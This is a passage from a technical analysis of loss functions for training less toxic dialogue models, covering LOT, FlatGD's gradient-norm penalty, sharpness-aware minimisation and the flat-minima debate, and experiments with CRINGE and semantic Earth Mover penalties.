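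As with unlikelihood, the gradient on the insult shrinks as the insult becomes rarer. If the dialogue model produced the insult only 1% of the time and split the remaining probability as before, the gradient would be 0.014.

### No paired replies

DPO needs a safe and a toxic reply to the same message. The LOT loss also contrasts safe and toxic behaviour in the same context, but it gets both from the reference models. The safe and toxic replies used to train those models can therefore come from unrelated conversations, and the dialogue model can train on contexts with only one recorded reply, or with no toxic one, so ProsocialDialog, which has no toxic replies, can be used.

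The FlatGD paper also counts not needing pairs as an advantage over CRINGE, but CRINGE does not need them either. LOT still needs labels, because someone has to sort the replies that train the reference models into clean and toxic.

This loss has a clearer advantage over unlikelihood and CRINGE in how it treats harmless words inside toxic replies. In the earlier example "i hate you", unlikelihood gave the hostile word the smallest push. Suppose the dialogue model's probabilities are the same as in that example, and the two references agree about what can open a reply and about what follows "i hate". After "i", however, the clean model continues with "hate" 0.1% of the time and the toxic model 20%. With equal weights, the two divergences cancel wherever the references agree, so the gradients for "i" and "you" are zero. The gradient for "hate" is about 0.024.

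The cancellation also limits the choice of weights. Where the references agree, the two terms reduce to $(w_c - w_\tau)\,\mathrm{JS}(p_\theta, p^c)$. If $w_c$ is larger, training pulls the dialogue model towards what both references do, including writing grammatical English. If $w_\tau$ is larger, the coefficient is negative and training pushes the model away from this shared behaviour.

### When a low divergence guarantees low toxicity

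A low unlikelihood loss on a toxic reply limits only the probability of that exact wording, while a low divergence from the clean model limits the total probability of all toxic replies, including those nobody has thought of.

The proof uses the total variation distance, which *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a New Inequality Relating f-Divergences* (Sason, 2015) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. Let the outcomes be whole replies, and let $\mathrm{TV}$ be this distance between the dialogue model and the clean model. The toxic replies are one such set, so the two models' toxicity rates differ by at most $\mathrm{TV}$.

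A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, states that a Kullback-Leibler divergence in nats is at least twice the square of the corresponding distance. The average $m$ lies halfway between the two models, at a distance of $\mathrm{TV}/2$ from each. So each of the two divergences inside JS is at least $2(\mathrm{TV}/2)^2 = \mathrm{TV}^2/2$, and so is their mean. Therefore

$$|\,\text{toxicity of } p_\theta - \text{toxicity of } p^c\,| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV} \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_\theta, p^c)}$$

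In the example, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.0593}$, or 34 percentage points, while the actual difference is 25. Sason gives the exact minimum of the divergence for each distance (his version of the divergence is twice as large as the one here), but his formula lowers the limit only from 34.4 points to 34.1. No general limit can be tighter than Sason's, because two models whose toxicity rates are equally far above and below 50% can reach it.

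Because the bound depends on the square root of the divergence, the divergence must be very small to guarantee a toxicity rate close to the clean model's. It must be below 0.00125 nats to guarantee a rate within 5 percentage points, and below 0.00005 nats to guarantee one within 1 point. If the divergence exceeds 0.5 nats, the bound places no limit on the toxicity rate.

Knowing that the clean model is rarely toxic gives a much tighter limit on the dialogue model's toxicity rate. Merging the polite and evasive replies into one category cannot raise the divergence, so a model that is 0.059 nats from a clean model with 5% insults can insult at most about 30% of the time, which is almost exactly the dialogue model's actual rate. If the clean model is never toxic, each toxic reply $y$ adds $\frac12 p_\theta(y)\ln 2$ to the divergence, and all the other replies together add at least zero. The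 toxicity rate is then at most $2\,\mathrm{JS}/\ln 2$, or 2.9 times the divergence, so a divergence of 0.0035 nats guarantees a rate below 1%.

The distance to the toxic model gives no such guarantee. A model that answers every message with insults the toxic model never uses has the maximum divergence from it.

This matters for the FlatGD claim because optimisation lowers the combined loss, not the clean divergence alone. With equal weights, the two divergence terms sum to $-0.231$ for a model that never insults but evades 80% of the time and is polite the other 20%. They sum to $-0.258$ for the clean model, which insults 5% of the time. The clean model therefore has a lower loss despite its higher toxicity rate, because the divergences depend on every difference between the models, and here evasiveness outweighs insults. A developer who wants the guarantee has to measure the clean divergence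 separately.

### Token-by-token divergences

The bound assumes a divergence over whole replies. No program can sum over all possible replies, so the LOT loss compares the models' next-token probabilities at each position. This gives a weaker guarantee because small differences accumulate over the reply.

Wen and colleagues prove that the total variation distance over whole replies is at most the sum of the average distances between the next-token probabilities at each position. If replies have 20 tokens and the average divergence per token is 0.00125 nats, the average distance at one position is at most about 5 percentage points, but the bound for the whole reply is 100 points, which is the largest possible distance.

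The problem would remain even with a tighter proof. Suppose the clean model never uses slurs and the dialogue model differs only in having a 1% chance of producing one at each position. The divergence per token is 0.0035 nats, which looks negligible, but the chance that a 20-token reply contains at least one slur is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18%.

Adding up the divergences per token does not give the divergence over whole replies. The sum over 20 tokens can reach $20\ln 2$, while the divergence over whole replies cannot exceed $\ln 2$. Wen and colleagues derive an exact decomposition, but it requires averaging the models' next-token distributions at each step, with each model weighted by the probability it assigns to the reply so far. Weighting the models equally is easier to compute but gives only an approximation.

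How much a low loss shows also depends on how the replies begin. The bound of Wen and colleagues requires replies from one of the two models under comparison, and their training method samples new replies from the model in training. LOT presumably computes its divergences along the recorded training replies, as likelihood training does. If so, a low loss shows that the dialogue model continues those replies much as the clean model would. If the dialogue model tends to open its own replies in ways that are rare in the data, the loss contains little information about how it continues them. BAD's offensive replies help here because the references can then provide a training signal for continuing after a rude beginning.

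### A minimum beyond the clean model

If the loss contained only the clean divergence, its minimum would be a copy of the clean model, with 5% insults in the example. Subtracting the toxic divergence moves the minimum further from the toxic model. Where the dialogue model equals the clean one, the clean divergence has zero slope, so a small step in any direction barely changes it. The toxic divergence still has a slope there, so a small step away from the toxic model lowers the total loss.

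With equal weights, the loss in the example is lowest when 80% of replies are polite, 20% are evasive and none are insults. With a weight of 3 on the clean divergence and 2 on the toxic one, it is lowest at 77% polite, 23% evasive and 0.006% insults. The trained model can therefore be much less toxic than the clean reference model it was supposed to resemble. Fine-tuning on clean replies alone has no comparable effect, because its loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution of the clean data.

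Those minima leave out the likelihood loss, which pulls the model towards its training replies. In the LOT paper, Khalatbari and colleagues contrast their model, which they fine-tuned on BAD, with a baseline fine-tuned only on BAD's safe messages. The likelihood loss therefore seems to have covered toxic replies too, and would have made them more likely while the divergences made them less likely. Which effect is stronger depends on the weights, which are uncertain from the published formulas.

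The FlatGD paper gives the full objective as $\alpha$ times the likelihood loss, plus $\beta$ times Safety_loss, plus $\lambda$ times a penalty on steep slopes. But its formula for Safety_loss already uses $\beta$ to weight the toxic divergence and $\gamma$ to weight the clean one. The paper's settings are $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 3$. If $\beta$ applies only inside Safety_loss, the weights $w_0$, $w_c$ and $w_\tau$ are 1, 3 and 2. If it also multiplies Safety_loss as a whole, they are 1, 6 and 4. The table shows how this affects the example, again assuming that 30% of the training replies are insults.

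| Loss | Polite | Evasive | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergences only, weights 3 and 2 | 76.9% | 23.1% | 0.006% |
| Likelihood and divergences, weights 1, 3 and 2 | 66.4% | 23.8% | 9.8% |
| Likelihood and divergences, weights 1, 6 and 4 | 70.6% | 24.0% | 5.4% |

Counting $\beta$ twice instead of once doubles the weights of both divergences. This doesn't change which model minimises the divergences alone, since their ratio stays the same, but it nearly halves the insults once the likelihood loss is included. The model at the minimum still insults more often than the clean model, slightly if $\beta$ is counted twice and considerably if it is counted once. If the training replies to this message contained no insults, the weights 1, 3 and 2 would give an insult rate below 0.001%. So the trained model can be safer than its clean reference, but toxic replies in the likelihood term can cancel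 that advantage.

The weight $\lambda$ has a similar problem. It appears both inside the slope penalty and in front of it, and the settings table gives no value for it, so readers can't tell how strongly FlatGD penalises steep slopes. The LOT paper gives no values for any of its three weights, and it assigns the letters differently, with $\gamma$ for the toxic divergence. The balance between the loss terms also depends on the base of the logarithm. Both papers mention that the divergence lies between 0 and 1 with base-2 logarithms, and using that base would make both divergences 1.44 times as large relative to a likelihood loss in nats.

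### What the references get wrong

Suppose the second reply in the example is a veiled insult instead of an evasion, and annotators had labelled such replies as safe. Every number stays the same. With the weights 3 and 2 and no likelihood loss, training still removes the open insult, but the model at the minimum now insults users 23% of the time. The guarantee still holds but is much less useful, because it limits the distance to a clean model whose real toxicity rate is 30%. Optimising the loss better would not reveal the labelling mistake.

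The loss has a more general weakness with hostile messages. Khalatbari and colleagues argue that a model trained only on clean data copes poorly with toxic input, yet they train their clean reference this way. When a user is abusive, pulling the model towards the clean reference may make it agree with the user or reply poorly in some other way. The toxic reference can compensate if it has learned which replies to abuse are toxic, and BAD contains many such replies.

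Neither reference helps with a kind of abuse unlike anything in its fine-tuning data. When both references start from the same pre-trained model, as in FlatGD, they will probably respond similarly to messages containing such abuse. If the clean divergence has the larger weight, the loss then keeps the dialogue model close to those shared responses, including any toxicity left over from pre-training.

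## Why a flatter minimum might mean fewer toxic replies

FlatGD is designed to lower Safety_loss on new conversations by steering training towards flat minima. Khalatbari and colleagues argue that a model at such a minimum is more robust to changes in the data, so it should respond safely to kinds of abuse its training did not cover.

### The full objective

FlatGD minimises

$$J(\theta) = \alpha\,L_{LM}(\theta) + \beta\,L_S(\theta) + \lambda\,\|\nabla L_S(\theta)\|$$

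Here $L_{LM}$ is the likelihood loss and $L_S$ is Safety_loss, which pulls the model towards the clean reference and away from the toxic one. The last term is the gradient penalty, and $\lambda$ here is its total weight. The double bars denote the norm of the gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The penalty applies only to Safety_loss. This fits the argument, because lowering the likelihood loss does not in itself make a model safer.

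### One training step

For each batch of 64 examples, the training program runs the dialogue model and both references and computes the two losses. It then computes the gradient of Safety_loss, $g$, without yet changing any weights. Finally it differentiates the whole objective, including the norm of $g$, and updates the weights. The penalty contributes

$$\lambda\,H\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

to this update, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of Safety_loss. The product of $H$ and $g/\|g\|$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move straight uphill. If the slope steepens quickly in that direction, the penalty pushes the weights strongly the other way.

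For a model with 400 million weights, the Hessian has $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ entries, far too many to store. Automatic differentiation can compute the product without building the matrix. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, use a simpler approximation. They compute the gradient at the current weights and at a point a small distance $r$ along the gradient, then divide the difference by $r$. Two years before FlatGD, they added the same penalty to an ordinary loss for image classification.

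Either way, each batch needs a second gradient computation. According to *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025), this doubles the computation needed for training, and its method saves time by penalising only a few layers. Khalatbari and colleagues say the two references do not lengthen training because all three models run in parallel, but the second gradient still requires extra computation.

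### Implicit gradient regularisation

Khalatbari and colleagues base the penalty on a result about ordinary gradient descent, which they say has a built-in bias towards paths with small gradients. They wrongly credit this result, and the technique behind it, backward error analysis, to *FedSoup* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). FedSoup is a method for training medical image classifiers across hospitals that cannot share patient data. It seeks flat minima by averaging the weights of several models, but the paper contains no backward error analysis.

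The result comes from Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*. Gradient descent moves in steps of finite size. If the steps were infinitely small, the weights would follow a smooth path that always runs straight downhill. A finite step leaves this path, because the slope changes along the way and the step ignores the change. Backward error analysis looks for a slightly different loss whose smooth path matches the actual steps more closely. For a learning rate $\eta$, Barrett and Dherin found that this loss is

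$$\tilde L(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2$$

With $L = \theta^2/2$, a starting weight of 1 and a learning rate of 0.2, one step of gradient descent moves the weight to 0.800. Following the smooth path of $L$ for the same time moves it to 0.819. Following the smooth path of $\tilde L$, which adds a small gradient penalty to $L$, moves it to 0.803, much closer to the actual step. Gradient descent therefore behaves roughly as if the loss included this penalty.

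Barrett and Dherin tested this on small image classifiers. Larger learning rates led to flatter minima and lower test error. Training becomes unstable if the learning rate is too large, so they also added the penalty explicitly, with a weight they chose. This raised the accuracy of one of the classifiers.

That experiment is closer to FlatGD than the implicit effect is. At FlatGD's learning rate of 0.000005, the implicit penalty has a weight of about one millionth. The original analysis also covers only plain gradient descent on the full data set. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extended it to training in batches, and *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) to Adam, the optimiser that developers commonly use for language models.

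FlatGD also penalises the gradient norm, whereas Barrett and Dherin penalise its square. A squared penalty changes the update less as the gradient shrinks, while the change from FlatGD's penalty depends only on the gradient's direction and the curvature.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

A second line of work leads to almost the same penalty. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed minimising the worst loss within a small distance $\rho$ of the current weights instead of the loss at those weights. Their method, known as SAM, is based on a theorem that, with high probability, the expected loss on new data is at most this worst training loss plus a term that grows with the size of the weights relative to $\rho$. The theorem assumes the new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

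To see how SAM relates to a gradient penalty, expand the loss around the current weights for a small change $\epsilon$:

$$L(\theta+\epsilon) \approx L(\theta) + \epsilon^\top \nabla L(\theta) + \tfrac12\,\epsilon^\top H\,\epsilon$$

If $\epsilon$ is no longer than $\rho$, the middle term is at most $\rho\,\|\nabla L\|$, which it reaches when $\epsilon$ points straight uphill. The last term is at most $\rho^2\kappa/2$, where $\kappa$ is the largest curvature, meaning the largest eigenvalue of $H$. So the worst loss nearby is about

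$$L(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\| + \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\kappa$$

This is a slight overestimate if the steepest direction differs from the most curved one. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expansion to explain ShaPO. ShaPO applies SAM to safety losses such as DPO but perturbs only the weights most closely tied to safety.

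The last two terms of FlatGD's objective are $\beta$ times the first two terms of this expansion, with $\rho = \lambda/\beta$. FlatGD omits the third term, the curvature.

SAM approximates the worst loss by moving the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill. It computes the gradient there, then applies it to the original weights. Zhao, Zhang and Hu show that this is the special case of their own approximation in which the penalty weight equals $r$. Other penalty weights often worked better. With one large image classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, the error was 16.9% with ordinary training, 14.9% with SAM and 14.3% with their method. In one test on an older network, however, both methods did slightly worse than ordinary training.

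Foret and colleagues compared SAM with ordinary training, allowing the latter twice as many passes through the data to make up for SAM's extra computation. SAM still had lower error, for example 1.6% against 2.2% on CIFAR-10. It is less clear why SAM works. When Foret and colleagues restored the second-order terms that their approximation leaves out, the results got worse. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, found that the gradient SAM applies usually points toward the worst nearby point more accurately than the local gradient does, but is often still inaccurate. SAM's success is therefore only indirect support for the expansion above and for a penalty that keeps just part of it.

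### What the penalty does at a minimum

The gradient is zero at every minimum, sharp or flat, so a gradient penalty has the same value at both. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight, $L = h\theta^2/2$, where $h$ is the curvature. The slope, $h\theta$, is zero at the minimum whether $h$ is 1 or 10. But the worst loss within a distance of 0.1 of the minimum is 0.005 for the flat valley ($h = 1$) and 0.05 for the sharp one ($h = 10$). This difference comes entirely from the curvature term, which FlatGD lacks.

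Zhao, Zhang and Hu justify their penalty by noting that the gradient limits how much the loss can change nearby. But this limit depends on the largest gradient in the neighbourhood, not the gradient at the point itself. *EFlat-LoRA* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant of SAM that penalises that largest gradient. In the example, the largest gradient around the minimum is $0.1h$, so this variant would favour the flat valley even at the minimum.

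FlatGD's penalty can still matter before training reaches a minimum. At a loss of 0.05, the slope is 0.32 in the flat valley and 1 in the sharp one, so the penalty is about three times as large there. FlatGD's training lasts only two passes through the data and probably stops well short of a minimum.

The penalty can also change which minimum the weights approach. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and predicts $abx$ for an input $x$. If the right answer for $x = 1$ is 1, every pair with $ab = 1$ is a minimum, and the largest curvature at that minimum is $a^2 + b^2$. The flattest minima, such as $a = b = 1$, have a curvature of 2. Starting from $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, gradient descent with very small steps ends at a minimum with a curvature of 4.47. Adding FlatGD's type of penalty with a coefficient of 1 lowers this to about 4.3. Even an arbitrarily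 large coefficient lowers it only to about 4.2, because the penalty stops acting once the prediction is right. Barrett and Dherin also stress that their implicit penalty does not help training escape from a local minimum.

Training in batches weakens the objection. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) shows that the implicit penalty then applies to each batch's gradient separately, and so does FlatGD's explicit penalty. Suppose two batches have losses $h(\theta-d)^2/2$ and $h(\theta+d)^2/2$. At $\theta = 0$ their average gradient is zero, but each has a gradient of size $hd$, so raising the curvature $h$ from 1 to 10 makes the penalty ten times as large. At a minimum of the average loss, the penalty therefore measures how much the batch gradients differ, and they tend to differ more where the loss is sharper.

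The likelihood loss also has an effect unrelated to flatness. It usually pulls the weights away from the minimum of Safety_loss, so training ends where the gradient of Safety_loss is not zero. For example, suppose Safety_loss is $L_S = \theta^2/2$, which is lowest at 0, and the likelihood loss is $L_{LM} = (\theta-1)^2/2$, which is lowest at 1, each with a weight of 1. Without the penalty, their sum is lowest at $\theta = 0.5$. A penalty with $\lambda = 0.25$ moves the minimum to 0.375, and Safety_loss falls from 0.125 to 0.070.

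Raising the weight of Safety_loss from 1 to 1.67 would have exactly the same effect without any penalty. FlatGD might therefore reduce toxicity simply by putting more weight on safety relative to likelihood. Testing this would require comparing FlatGD with models trained on Safety_loss at several larger weights, and the FlatGD paper describes no such comparison.

### Whether flat minima generalise better

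The usual argument for flatness is that new data shift the loss slightly, and this shift does less harm at a flat minimum. If the minimum on new conversations lies 0.1 away from the one on training conversations, a model at the training minimum has an extra loss of 0.005 in the flat valley and 0.05 in the sharp one. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) traces a second argument, based on simplicity, to Hinton, Hochreiter and others in the 1990s. At a flat minimum, rounding the weights does little harm, so a shorter description of the model is enough, and simpler models tend to generalise better. Early experiments supported the idea. Keskar and colleagues found in 2016 that training with very large batches led to sharper minima and worse test results.

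In 2017, Dinh and colleagues raised a serious objection by showing that the weights of many networks can be rescaled to change the sharpness as much as one likes without changing any output. In the two-weight model, the pairs $a = b = 1$ and $a = 4$, $b = 0.25$ give the same prediction for every input, yet their curvatures are 2 and about 16. Since both models make the same errors on new data, the curvature cannot determine those errors. The argument from shifted data fails here because it assumes that the shift is equally large for both models, but rescaling changes the distances between weights as well as the curvature.

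One reply is to measure sharpness relative to the size of the weights. This "adaptive sharpness" allows larger changes to larger weights, and gives a curvature of 2 for both pairs in the example. FlatGD's penalty makes no such adjustment. If both pairs are slightly off, with $ab = 0.9$, the penalty for $a = 4$ is about three times the penalty for equal weights, although the two models behave identically. Khalatbari and colleagues support their claim about flat minima with a 2021 paper by Petzka and colleagues, but FlatGD does not penalise the measure proposed in that paper, which is one of those designed to withstand rescaling.

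Correcting for scale does not settle the dispute. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) measured adaptive sharpness in many modern networks, mostly transformers like BlenderBot. Among 56 image classifiers trained from scratch, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. Sharpness was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate, and these settings sometimes went with better generalisation and sometimes with worse. In several cases the sharper models did better on data unlike the training data. This is relevant to FlatGD, which is meant to handle unfamiliar forms of abuse, though none of these networks was a dialogue model trained with a safety loss.

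Later theory has produced cleaner counterexamples to the idea that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs convex problems, which are much simpler than neural networks, where flat minima generalise poorly and sharp ones perfectly. It also proves that SAM can generalise poorly even when the loss is smooth and some setting of the weights fits all the data. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) shows that rescaling can also flatten a solution that fits the training data but fails on new data.

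Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) argue in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* that the right amount of sharpness depends on what the model has to learn. In their experiments, a tighter boundary between two classes could make the minimum sharper even when the model classified everything correctly. Large models trained with SAM or other forms of regularisation often ended in sharper minima than models trained without them, and sometimes generalised better. A safe dialogue model may also need some tight boundaries, since the same reply can be harmless after one message and dangerous after another.

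Methods that seek flatness can still be useful. Deng and colleagues adapted SAM to the fine-tuning of language models and gained an average of 1.0 percentage point over a standard fine-tuning method on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. FedSoup reached flatter minima than its competitors and did better on images from a hospital left out of training, at least in the larger of its two data sets. These results show that the methods work on certain tasks, but not that flatness is the reason. Theory makes it plausible that FlatGD would do better on new conversations, but does not predict that it will.

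The theory is weakest for new kinds of abuse. The bound of Foret and colleagues does not cover them, because it holds only if new data resemble the training data. The bound that Chen and colleagues use for FedSoup allows for a change of domain, but it adds a term for the distance between the old and new distributions. A flatter minimum does not reduce that term, which is large when users invent forms of abuse that are missing from BAD.

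### From a lower Safety_loss to fewer toxic replies

Even if flatter minima always generalised better, the result would only be a lower Safety_loss on new conversations. Khalatbari and colleagues go further, writing in their conclusion that the penalty discourages regions "where the gradient and consequently the toxicity are higher". This wrongly treats a steep slope as a sign of toxicity.

The three-reply example from the previous section rules out a general link between the size of the gradient and toxicity. With equal weights on the two divergences, the gradient of Safety_loss with respect to the scores has a norm of 0.21 when the dialogue model insults users 30% of the time. The norm is 0.026 when it insults them 1% of the time, and only 0.010 when it insults them 99% of the time. It is so small at 99% because, when one reply is almost certain, small changes in the scores barely change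 the reply probabilities. A penalty on the gradient norm would therefore be smallest for the most toxic of the three models. Near that point, the penalty would push the model towards more insults, and only Safety_loss itself would push it back. A fine-tuned chatbot is unlikely to start out so toxic, however.

Their other, more careful explanation is that FlatGD lowers toxicity because it reaches a lower test error on Safety_loss, as opposed to the likelihood loss. This still assumes that a model with a lower Safety_loss gives fewer toxic replies, and flatness has no bearing on whether that is true. As the previous section showed, the assumption can fail because evasiveness sometimes raises the loss more than insults do, or because annotators marked veiled insults as safe. With such labels, a flatter minimum could even make the model repeat those insults more reliably in new conversations.

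## Experiments that change the loss

Researchers fine-tune copies of one model with different losses and compare the replies. They do this to find out how far a negative example affects replies that nobody labelled and where the removed probability goes in a real network, because formulas can't show either. Ideally, the copies see the same data for the same number of steps and are tuned equally carefully, so that only the loss can explain a difference.

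It is hard to give a safety loss and its baseline the same data, because the safety loss uses toxic replies that clean training discards. Training the baseline on all the data with the likelihood loss gives it the same examples, but also teaches it to imitate the toxic ones. Without a safety loss, a developer would realistically train only on the safe replies, but that baseline gets less data. Safety losses also have extra weights to tune, and some need reference models or repeated rounds of training, so part of a gain can come from extra tuning or computing power.

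### CRINGE on BlenderBot

In 2022, Adolphs and colleagues tested CRINGE on the 400-million-parameter BlenderBot, starting from the version pre-trained on Reddit. They fine-tuned it on BAD, the Build it Break it Fix it messages and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Each model then replied to toxic Wikipedia comments, and a classifier marked the replies as safe or unsafe. To check ordinary conversation, they compared the models' replies to ConvAI2 prompts with the human replies, using F1, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 100.

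| Method | Safe replies (main classifier) | Safe replies (Perspective) | F1 on ConvAI2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit pre-training only | 59.4% | 77.2% | 15.9 |
| Reranker | 74.6% | not reported | 15.3 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 93.8% | 16.5 |
| Director | 95.2% | 100.0% | 16.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, iterative | 99.9% | 99.9% | 16.6 |

The fairest comparison is between unlikelihood and one round of CRINGE, because both started from the same model and used the same labelled data, and Adolphs and colleagues tried four weights for the negative term in each. CRINGE left 5.5% of replies unsafe, against 13.3% for unlikelihood. Perspective, a separate toxicity classifier, also flagged about 60% fewer replies as unsafe with CRINGE. This is consistent with CRINGE's stronger push against rare toxic tokens.

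Without a special loss, Director did as well as one round of CRINGE. It adds a second output to the model, which rates each possible next token as acceptable or not, and combines the two outputs when the chatbot writes. The reranker, which only picks the safest of several finished replies, did much worse.

Iterative training brought unsafe replies down to 0.1%, but this gain can't be credited to the loss alone. In the second round, the model trained on its own replies, labelled by the same classifier that later evaluated the results. Perspective gave a similar figure, which suggests that the model had not merely learned to score well on that classifier. Adolphs and colleagues did not give unlikelihood a second round, so nobody knows how much of the gap a second round would have closed.

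A second round of training can also hurt performance. In another experiment, the researchers trained a larger model on users' positive and negative feedback about its replies. The second round raised the F1 score on familiar topics from 17.5 to 18.0 but lowered it on new topics from 18.4 to 17.8, slightly below the 18.5 achieved with unlikelihood training. The researchers suspect overfitting. The test measured similarity to human replies, not safety, but a safety loss faces the same risk when users invent new kinds of abuse.

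In the safety experiment, F1 on ordinary conversation did not drop, but F1 is a poor measure of how the model handles toxic messages. In all three examples printed in the paper, the iterative CRINGE model opens with "I'm sorry", and in two it then changes the subject to hobbies or pets. These replies are safe, but they are similar to the canned replies that Xu and colleagues had trained BlenderBot to give using the likelihood loss.

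A bigger gap is that the experiment includes no model fine-tuned only on the safe messages, so it doesn't test whether negative examples are needed at all. Some of the improvement over the pre-trained model may come from training on the safe messages.

### LOT and its ablation

Khalatbari and colleagues included a clean-data baseline when they tested LOT in 2023. They fine-tuned BlenderBot-small on BAD and scored its single replies with the toxicity classifier from the ParlAI research toolkit. They also ran an ablation, removing parts of the loss one at a time.

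| Training | Toxicity score | Perplexity of replies |
|---|---|---|
| None on BAD | 3.130 | 14.8 |
| Likelihood, all of BAD | 2.825 | 15.7 |
| Likelihood, safe messages only | 1.163 | 8.0 |
| LOT, push away from the toxic model only | 1.270 | 7.7 |
| LOT, pull towards the clean model only | 1.229 | 7.0 |
| LOT, both, with Kullback-Leibler | 0.656 | 7.1 |
| LOT, both, with Jensen-Shannon | 0.610 | 7.3 |

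Training with the full loss gave roughly half the score of training on clean data, while using either divergence alone did no better than clean data. LOT's replies were also slightly more fluent, as measured by perplexity, but their wording was slightly less varied.

The paper gives no unit for the toxicity score. If it is a percentage of replies to the 2,598 messages in BAD's test set, the full LOT model gave about 16 toxic replies and the clean-data model about 30. That difference is only about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The clean-data model and the two single-term versions would differ by two or three replies, and the two divergences by about one. The scores are also surprisingly low for a model trained on so many offensive messages, so the classifier may have missed some toxic replies.

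Khalatbari and colleagues say they compared LOT with clean-data training under identical conditions, but the LOT model was also trained on BAD's offensive messages. The comparison with likelihood training on all of BAD does hold the data constant, and there LOT lowered the score from 2.825 to 0.610. This shows, unsurprisingly, that the loss makes much better use of toxic examples than imitation does.

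The ablation is more informative because every version trained on the same data. It suggests that a model needs both a good example and a bad one, but the result may instead arise because removing a term reduces the total weight on safety relative to the likelihood loss. In LOT, the likelihood loss apparently covers toxic replies too.

In the earlier three-reply example, with weights 1, 3 and 2 and insults in 30% of the training replies, the loss is lowest at 18% insults with the pull alone, 13% with the push alone and 10% with both. At these weights, the two terms together beat either one alone. But leaving out the pull and doubling the weight of the push from 2 to 4 moves the minimum to under 6%, so a single term can beat the pair if it is strong enough. Ruling this out in the real experiment would require tuning the weight separately for each single-term version, and the paper does not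 describe such tuning.

Human judges also judged LOT safer than both the model trained on all of BAD and Defender, a method that masks suspicious words and generates the reply again. They did not compare LOT with the clean-data model, which came closest to it in the automatic test. Comparisons with CRINGE and unlikelihood first appeared in the FlatGD paper.

### A penalty based on word meaning

LOT needs enough toxic replies to train a whole reference model. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) manage with as few as 100 by using each one to penalise words of similar meaning. Their loss uses token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens in a model's vocabulary. Tokens with related meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions.

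The Earth Mover Distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, as if moving piles of earth. Here the work of moving a unit of probability between two tokens is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is near zero for synonyms and one for unrelated words. At each position of an unsafe reply, training increases the Earth Mover Distance between the model's predictions and the unsafe token.

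Suppose again that 20% of replies open with a labelled insult, 15% with an insult the annotators missed and 65% with harmless words. The two insults have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the harmless words have a cosine similarity of 0 with both. The distance is then $0.15 \times 0.2 + 0.65 \times 1 = 0.68$. Moving the labelled insult's probability to the missed one would raise the distance by only 0.04, while moving it to harmless words would raise it by 0.20. The gradient pushes down both insults, with a size of 0.136 for the labelled one and 0.072 for the missed one, whereas unlikelihood would push the missed one up.

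Because the distance is generally slow to compute, Lu and colleagues maximise a simpler quantity. For an unsafe reply, the loss is

$$L_{EMD}(\theta) = -\sum_t \Bigl\| e(y^-_t) - \sum_v p_\theta(v \mid x, y^-_{<t})\, e(v) \Bigr\|^2$$

where $e(v)$ is the embedding of token $v$, scaled to length one. The inner sum is the average embedding of the model's predictions. Each squared distance is at most 4, so the loss has a lower bound and can't run away like gradient ascent.

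The shortcut is unnecessary here because the only target is a single unsafe token. All the probability has to move to that token, so the exact distance is the average cost computed above. The squared distance in the formula equals twice the exact distance minus a measure of how widely the predictions spread in embedding space. It therefore also rewards the model for concentrating on a narrow group of tokens, which is not part of the stated aim. The loss also penalises every word of an unsafe reply, so it relies on ordinary training data to protect the harmless ones.

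Lu and colleagues fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, adding the penalty to the likelihood loss on 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers from the Alpaca data set. To get the unsafe replies, they fine-tuned each model on Alpaca alone, gave it toxic prompts and kept the answers that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. The finished models then answered 518 toxic prompts from four test sets.

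The comparison penalty was $-\log(1-p)$, which is related to unlikelihood and doesn't take meaning into account. With 1,000 unsafe training replies, every model gave at most 4 harmful answers out of 518 under either penalty. With 100, the models gave between 5 and 10 under the distance penalty and between 16 and 74 under the comparison penalty. The moderation classifier that selected the training replies apparently also counted the harmful answers, so the models may have learned to avoid what that classifier flags rather than harmful answers in general.

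KTO, a preference loss that accepts single replies marked as good or bad, hardly improved safety on the same data and lowered the quality of ordinary answers. GPT-4o mini chose the KTO-trained Llama 7B's answers over those of an older OpenAI model 35% of the time, compared with 56% after standard fine-tuning and 57% with the distance penalty. Lu and colleagues attribute this to KTO's reference model, which was a raw base model that is easy to improve on.

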